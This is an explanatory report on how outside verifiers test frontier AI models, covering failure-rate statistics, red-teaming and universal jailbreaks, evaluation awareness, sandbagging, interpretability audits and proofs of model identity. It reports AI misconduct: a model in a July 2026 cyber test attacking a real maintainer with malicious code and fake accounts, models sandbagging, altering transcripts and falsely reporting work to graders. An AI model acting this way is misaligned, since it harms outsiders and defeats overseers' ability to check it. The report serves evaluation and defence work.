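To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. A developer could afford that many short chat requests, which software can send and score, but 3 million hacking runs of 100 million tokens each would take 300 trillion tokens. The developer of a popular product may still need to show a failure rate this low, because even rare failures add up over millions of requests.

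A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a verifier that sees one failure needs roughly 475 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. The verifier must also count every trial. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials in a batch. If the developer runs twenty such batches, it has about a 63% chance of getting at least one with no failures, which it could publish alone.

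Repeating a request adds less information than trying a new one. Suppose a verifier runs 300 trials, made up of 30 requests with ten attempts at each, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the request. The verifier then has close to 30 independent observations, and its upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 10% than 1%.

### When the bound fails

The calculation gives an average failure rate for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. For example, a filter might fail whenever a request contains one odd phrase, which ordinary users type once in 10 million requests. A test with 3 million ordinary requests would probably miss this failure. An attacker who discovers the phrase can make the filter fail every time, and if the attacker posts it online, many other people can do the same the next day.

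The bound also fails if the test differs from real use in a way that affects the failure rate. Suppose a model never gives dangerous advice in short conversations but does so in 5% of long ones, and long conversations make up a fifth of real use. The overall failure rate is 1%. A verifier that tested only short conversations could run 3 million of them without a failure and report a rate below one in a million, and running more of them would not reveal the error.

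Verifiers can reduce this second problem by sampling tasks from records of real use, where privacy rules allow it. They can also report results separately for long conversations, unusual languages or tasks where the model can use tools. These steps do not help against an attacker, who will look for whatever the sample left out.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers imitate attackers. They search for requests that get past a model's safeguards, rather than testing a sample of requests. They learn from each failed attempt and combine small weaknesses into a larger one. A common goal is a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that works on many different requests.

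OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such exercises. In one, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI's staff at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Testing a random sample of ordinary requests would almost certainly not have revealed the attack, because it needed several unusual steps in the right order.

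Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and versions of its models without some safeguards. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities and attacked again after each round of repairs. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. This is better evidence of improvement than a list of repaired flaws, because the same testers found the work getting harder.

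Even so, nobody can tell how many flaws remain. A red team searches a space of possible inputs far too large to cover, and its results depend on its skill, access and time. The 3/n bound does not apply, because the attempts are neither random nor independent. If a team finds nothing in 400 hours, the verifier can report only that this team, with a stated level of access, found nothing in that time. Another team may succeed with a better idea, and new attack methods keep appearing. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its experts later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests and used Codex to build a harness that applied it across a whole conversation.

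### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. It matters most for claims about what a model tends to do. These claims are already much harder to test than claims about ability, according to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. OpenAI's 2026 guidance leaves open how outsiders should evaluate them.

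Verifiers can check whether a model knows it is being tested by looking for remarks about it in the model's written reasoning, or by asking the model afterwards what it thought the task was for. Counting only spontaneous remarks can understate awareness. In tests of models from late 2025, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell a test from real use when asked.

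A third method is to change one cue and see whether behaviour changes, as Transluce did in August 2026 when it varied who the user appeared to be. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was asking. This is no longer visible in newer models, so a verifier who reads only the reasoning could miss the cue's effect. On 2 December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

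One response is to make tests more realistic, with believable files and tools that return plausible results. Another is to monitor real use. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and auditor, told Krywko that verifiers need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objected that such samples do not help to anticipate new problems. Samples of real use are the best evidence about common behaviour, but few ordinary users give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, and verifiers cannot wait for that to happen.

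When a model behaves well but suspects it is being tested, the verifier learns little about how it behaves elsewhere. Bad behavior is harder to dismiss, even if the model wrote that nothing was real, because it might write the same thing about a real situation.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, when a model performs below its real ability in a test, especially undermines capability claims because it makes a dangerous model look harmless. A low score can also come from a weak harness, a small budget, a refusal or a broken task. The verifier has to rule these out before concluding that the model is sandbagging.

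Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly. The scenario implied that a high score might block the model's release or lead the developer to remove the ability through "unlearning", a form of training. Apollo also ran comparison versions of the test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in both variants of one sandbagging test and scored 99.6% on another, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging.

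The model's reasoning makes this result harder to interpret. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, and in 0% of samples from the comparison versions. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it had no tendency to sandbag, or because it often guessed what Apollo was looking for. Apollo's design also works best on questions the model is known to be able to answer, but a verifier testing for a new and dangerous skill doesn't yet know what the model can do.

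To check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, verifiers can vary what it is told will happen if it scores highly, and look for odd patterns such as failing easy questions while passing harder ones. With white-box access, they can also search the model's internals for a hidden ability. None of the behavioural methods would reliably expose a model that underperformed consistently without revealing why in its written reasoning.

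### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 the UK institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It kept internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off to measure the models' full ability, since a real attacker would have the internet and might get past the filters. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

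AISI's *Incident Report*, released on 4 August, lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases people narrowly prevented it by being careful.

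Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records that Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs. This 21% rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would do so again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

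The institute's own decisions contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. The institute also had not told the model to leave outsiders alone, thinking the instruction unnecessary. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the mistaken instructions do not explain every case.

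Other evaluators had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed a set that contained the fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The testing firm Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its environments had also left internet access open by accident, and that some models had attacked real systems as a result.

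### What the institute learned by replaying the test

Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They added as many as 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test to the summary of past work that the model relied on just before it submitted the code. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

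With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample observed, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked where they had said an attack would cause harm. For some, the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question. A verifier therefore cannot rely on asking a model what it would do.

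Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model for why the maintainer must be simulated. The clearly invalid arguments the researchers found all favoured continuing. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

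They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the problem was more widespread. In each, a model had a permitted target, a history of failed attempts and an opportunity to attack someone outside the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, how often it wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated, and the main reason it gave for not going through with an attack.

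| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Wrote that tool results were fabricated | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
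| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 merits less confidence because it mostly stopped when something blocked it, so it might attack where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote, correctly, that its environment was fake. Even so, the targets were outside its assigned task.

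Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also flagged a possible alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The institute's data cannot separate the two explanations. Doing so would require a test that the newer models do not recognise, or reliable evidence from real use.

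### Tighter conditions for outside testing

The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access used to be standard in its cyber tests, but staff now have to justify it each time. They also run extra checks that a task can be solved by the intended route.

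Australian government guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends similar precautions for anyone who tests models with reduced safeguards. It advises testers to limit what an agent can reach, give it passwords that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions or on the model's built-in safeguards. The replays support this warning, since even a direct prohibition did not always stop Mythos 5.

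Stricter containment makes some tests less informative. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argued in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that evaluators must get as close as possible to the real threat to measure what a model can do. He and others suggest giving models controlled access to realistic online environments, possibly including the internet. A closed copy of the internet is safer, but a model may detect the copy or lack a tool that a real attacker would download. The evaluator would then have to report the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

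Developers also restricted who could see the evidence. Anthropic and the institute agreed that only a few researchers at each organization could read the full records of the incident, while a larger group saw redacted versions. The institute was also sharing the records with METR for an independent review.

For a time it looked as though British testers might lose access to new models. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The incident may not have been the reason, because the White House had decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The White House was reversing that decision by 11 October, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security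 as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

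## Examining a model from the inside

Behavioural tests often don't show why a model acted as it did. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs. Researchers have since tested this claim by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them.

### Four kinds of internal evidence

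A model's written reasoning is the easiest internal evidence to use because anyone can read it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. In one test, a supposed employee pressed the model to release another model without permission, and it refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour, but in its reasoning the model mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and the possibility that refusing would earn it more autonomy later.

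Model transcripts are becoming weaker evidence. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models may also tamper with the transcripts. The blogger James Henry writes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry adds that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

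A verifier with the weights can record those activations, change them while the model runs, or train the model further. A verifier with access to the training data may be able to find where a behaviour came from.

### Reading activations

A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by AISI, used probes for deception. The procedure was roughly this:

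1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, and follow the instruction with a true or false statement.
2. Record the activation h at one layer, which is one stage of the model's computation.
3. Find the numbers w and b that best separate the honest cases from the dishonest ones using the score s = w · h + b.
4. Compute the average score over each test transcript and compare it with the average for ordinary conversations.
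5. Check the probe by telling the model to underperform and seeing whether the score rises.

A high probe score means only that the activations resemble those from the dishonest examples, and harmless behavior can produce similar activations. Probes also detect only what someone has built them to detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes for cheating on tasks. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

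A feature dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, doesn't need a question in advance. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and training pushes most of the a values to zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. The verifier can then see which features are active when the model gives a suspicious answer. However, the dictionary may lack a feature for a concept that was rare in the text used to build it.

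*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. After training, the rebuilt activations preserved 60–80% of the variation between the originals.

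The translations often contain false details, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true statements. One translation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring words.

The researchers used the method to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The method found signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned being tested. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *natural language autoencoders*, reports a rate below 1% on real Claude.ai conversations. But on a blackmail scenario the translations showed awareness less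 often than the model's written remarks did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long transcript. The method can show that one test looks more artificial to a model than another, but its rates do not measure how often the model recognises a test.

### Training a model to reveal an ability

A verifier who is allowed to train the model can look for hidden ability more directly. For each test, Taylor and colleagues' auditors took one record of a stronger model solving a problem the suspect model struggled with. They trained the suspect model on that record many times, kept the version that improved most and reran the whole test. They expected a single example to teach little to a model that wasn't hiding ability, so a large improvement would suggest that the ability was already there.

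The example has to come from the right kind of task. Training models not to refuse requests brought out no hidden ability, and training on one kind of task did not expose a model that underperformed only on another. This makes the method hard to use for the most dangerous skills, because somebody has to produce a correct demonstration, which may be hazardous to write down.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

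Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations and found that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the model still answered in Russian after they replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

The translations led them to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. A verifier without access to the training data could have reported the odd behaviour but would have had to guess the cause.

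### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's 2025 game used a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The company first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why.

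*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game in which four teams with different kinds of access investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. This showed that an audit could uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. The game also did not measure false alarms, because it did not include an honest model that the teams could wrongly flag.

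Bricken, Wang and colleagues later repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). The agents succeeded with a feature dictionary built from text that included the invented study, and failed with one built from text that left it out. The dictionary may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried again with a different agent. It sometimes found the objective without access to the training data when it had translated activations, but a dictionary built from general text did not reliably help. When the agent could search the training data, it did better with only the early data than with all of it. Given all the data, it mostly searched the later stages of training, where it expected to find the cause, and missed the documents about the Oxford study.

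The planted flaw was unusual because the model had read a detailed description of its own bias. Successful audits often consisted of finding traces of that description. An objective that emerged by accident might not be described in anything the model had read.

### The sandbagging game

In Taylor and colleagues' game, a red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password let the red team prove that these models still had the ability. The other three models were honest, but two of them had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

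The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes, without being able to train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly; coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. They caught one sandbagger, accused all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a smaller model's real answers, so its mistakes looked natural.

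The honest models fared badly partly because of what the auditors expected. One was a small public model padded with extra layers that did nothing. It performed as a small model should, but the auditors believed it was larger, so they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. The game's rules rewarded confident accusations, which may have inflated that number.

Probes gave the best evidence in this phase. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on them. Their caution was reasonable because the red team had taught two models to overuse double negatives, which set off the probes.

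The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, and their score rose to two out of five. Training on a single example exposed Cedar and helped to clear an honest model. But the auditors became less sure about Oak, the sandbagger they had caught earlier, because they ran out of time to train it on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. When the researchers trained Oak on those tasks after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training sometimes improved honest models too. One gained 10 points on a set of science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it.

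Training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Removing it may be enough for a claim about dangerous abilities, because a verifier can report the higher score after training as the model's ability without deciding whether the model had been sandbagging.

The two phases do not compare black-box with white-box access, because the auditors had probes in both. The game also had only two sandbaggers and one team of auditors, too few to give reliable error rates. Its planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones, because training may unlock a password-protected ability more readily than one that a model withholds without having been deliberately trained to. They may also be harder to detect in another respect. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing, whereas a real sandbagger's written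 reasoning might reveal it.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, in February 2026. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Further training taught the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

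The table gives the overall success rates for several sets of tools. In the rows marked "with helper", a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the agent.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only talks to the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
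| User sampling, with helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | The agent chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without helper | As above, but the agent writes its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three need only the model's outputs, so Sheshadri and colleagues class them as black-box. However, they depend on control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not provide. A verifier that wants to use them should ask for that control in its contract.

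White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. The tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. Honesty steering worsened results for all types of model, because models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

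Internal tools look better in some individual cases. With chat alone, the agent found one group's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A feature dictionary raised this to 8, but prefilling written by a helper reached 15. No white-box tool helped find a model that gave only praise to Anthropic's researchers. User sampling exposed this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how it had been planted. It worked because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

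The benchmark does not measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. The main results also come from one older base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a fairly small investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable agent might make better use of the internal tools. But narrow training to plant a behaviour tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, which should have made those tools perform better than they would on a natural flaw.

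### What a human reader adds

In Treutlein and colleagues' game, an automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations covering three saboteur models and two harmless ones. A researcher who does similar work on Anthropic's real releases then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

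The automated tester's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including written statements of intent, but omitted it when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

This is a good result for an audit based on behaviour and written reasoning, but the test was easy. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and they sometimes did obvious damage such as deleting files. The auditor also worked for Anthropic, so the result does not show how an outsider less familiar with its models would do.

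### Limits as of December 2026

Lindsey wrote on 3 December that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show some of the reasons. The translations included false details, and what they revealed depended on the layer translated. For the model from the 2025 game, translations from just before the middle layer revealed its knowledge of reward-model bias, but translations from a later layer did not. An outside verifier would not know in advance which layer to translate.

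Researchers are not close to a full account of how a model works. Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems, and Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

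Developers can also undermine a probe, deliberately or not. Earlier research had shown that models can learn during training to evade detectors that read their activations, so Taylor and colleagues banned the red team from training models this way. A verifier has no one to enforce such a ban, so it should build its own probes and keep them secret from the developer, as it does with its test questions.

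Evidence from flaws that arise naturally is encouraging but limited. During training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Nothing in its written output explained why, but the translated activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. Because nobody planted this behaviour, the case is more realistic than the games, but the researchers had no known answer to check against and could not confirm the model's motive.

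### Whether deeper access is worth the security cost

Every additional person or computer with access to a model's weights is another target for thieves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Black-box tests also examine the system's behavior directly, while a probe score needs interpretation. In *AuditBench*, cleverly chosen prompts beat every internal tool on average, so a developer could reasonably question handing over its weights for a less effective method.

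Whether auditors need deeper access to a model depends on the safety claim. For claims about dangerous abilities, the case for deeper access is fairly strong. Examining Cedar for 160 person-hours without training it did not expose its hidden abilities, but training it on a single example did. For claims about how a model tends to behave, the auditing games give less reason to share weights, and activations are most useful for checking whether the model recognised a test. Casper and colleagues were right that outputs can be insufficient, but later experiments show that an auditor with deep access can still reach the wrong conclusion.

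For much of this work, the verifier does not need its own copy of the weights. The developer could keep them on its own servers, run the verifier's probes there and train a temporary copy on examples the verifier supplies. This would make theft less likely, but the verifier would need some proof, for instance from secure hardware, that the developer had run the right model.

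## Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A verifier that tests a model on the developer's own servers has only the developer's word that it is the right model. Customers later face the same problem. A test result is relevant to them only if the model, filters and settings they use match those tested, and a cheaper substitute may look the same in a chat window.

Mismatches between the model a developer released and the one a service runs are common enough to matter. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that replies from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. A company may compress a model to save money, add a hidden watermark to its text or set it up wrongly, and customers may never hear of the change. Anthropic's *Progress on provable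 inference for large language models* (2026) adds the possibility that an attacker has tampered with the replies.

Cryptography, secure hardware and statistics each offer ways to check for such changes. They can establish which model ran, or that a test followed agreed steps, but not that the model is safe, since a model that explains how to make nerve gas could also have a valid proof of identity.

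### Publishing a hash of the model

A commitment fixes the identity of a model without revealing its weights. The developer runs the weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string. The developer publishes the string before the test begins. Anyone who later receives the file can hash it again and compare the result with the published string.

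A hash of the weights alone would leave out much of the system. The developer can also hash the filters, standing instructions, settings and list of tools, and then hash those hashes together. It could later reveal one item, such as the version of a filter, and show that the item was included in the published hash while keeping everything else secret. Short items need random text added before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise hash every plausible setting until one matched.

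Hashing even a very large model takes only minutes, but a published hash does not show which file the developer's servers load. A verifier that holds the file needs to trust only the hash function, while a customer also has to trust that the developer is serving the model it hashed.

A hash mismatch shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. Storing the same weights in a different format produces a new hash even if the model's behaviour barely changes, and so does any correction to a filter.

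### Running an agreed test inside secure hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip measures the software as it loads and signs the measurements with a key that cannot leave the chip. Someone far away can then check the signature and learn which software is running, a process called remote attestation.

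Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use enclaves when a developer will not share its weights and an auditor will not share its questions. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. An enclave starts from publicly available software, creates a new encryption key and issues an attestation covering both.
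3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends its weights and the auditor sends its test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single combined score.
5. The enclave signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and publishes it in a public log.
6. Customers later use the model through another enclave, which refuses to load any model whose hash does not match the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

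The signature proves that this test gave this score on these weights. Whether the questions were any good is a separate matter.

The 2025 prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon's enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It was slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the same model on a GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues list, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Their introduction gives a multiple of 21.7, but that is for an ordinary processor without the added cost of the enclave. They expect a version using GPUs with built-in security to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

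Because the enclave had limited memory, the researchers stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process. For larger models, Schnabl and colleagues suggest testing a compressed copy and serving the full version, with an attestation that the copy was made from the full version. Even with that proof, one version might refuse a dangerous request that the other answers.

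Everyone involved must also trust the company that makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would let readers rely on whichever maker they trust. But it would also put the weights and questions at greater risk, because breaking one enclave would be enough to leak them.

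Attestation on Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This is a serious gap when the developer under suspicion owns the building where the chips are. A sceptical verifier might therefore want the test to run in a data centre that the developer does not control.

Developers have their own reasons to adopt this hardware. In a report with the security firm Pattern Labs, Anthropic described "confidential inference", which keeps data encrypted except inside servers that attestation has shown to be trustworthy. One aim is to protect model weights from theft. Customers could use the same kind of attestation to check a model's identity, but only if the developer published the hash of the model that a verifier had tested.

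### Proving which model produced a reply

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that a committed model produces a certain output from a certain input. The customer no longer has to trust a chip maker, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 overview, explains that a proof certifies the requested work only when it ties together the model, the input and the computation. The overview also says that producing proofs takes more resources than checking them.

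A simple example shows why checking can be so much cheaper. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way would take a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether

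A(Br) = Cr

This check takes only about 3 million multiplications. If any entry in C is wrong, a random column drawn from a large enough range of numbers will almost certainly reveal the error. Practical proof systems use related random checks, with commitments in place of the matrices so that the checker never sees the weights. They also cover other operations, such as rounding.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with academic and industry partners, applies this idea to a large model. The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. When a customer sends a request, the provider replies as usual. It then repeats the computation on separate hardware, records the steps and generates a proof. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. This process reveals the model's architecture but not its weights.

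Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. The table gives results reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Generating proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
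| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, with no GPU |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

These results are a large improvement. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. Comparisons between systems are rough because the hardware and tasks differ. The start-up Attestable announced fast results in August 2026, but noze noted on 12 August that outsiders could not rerun its benchmarks. Anthropic published FlashProve's code, so others can repeat its measurements.

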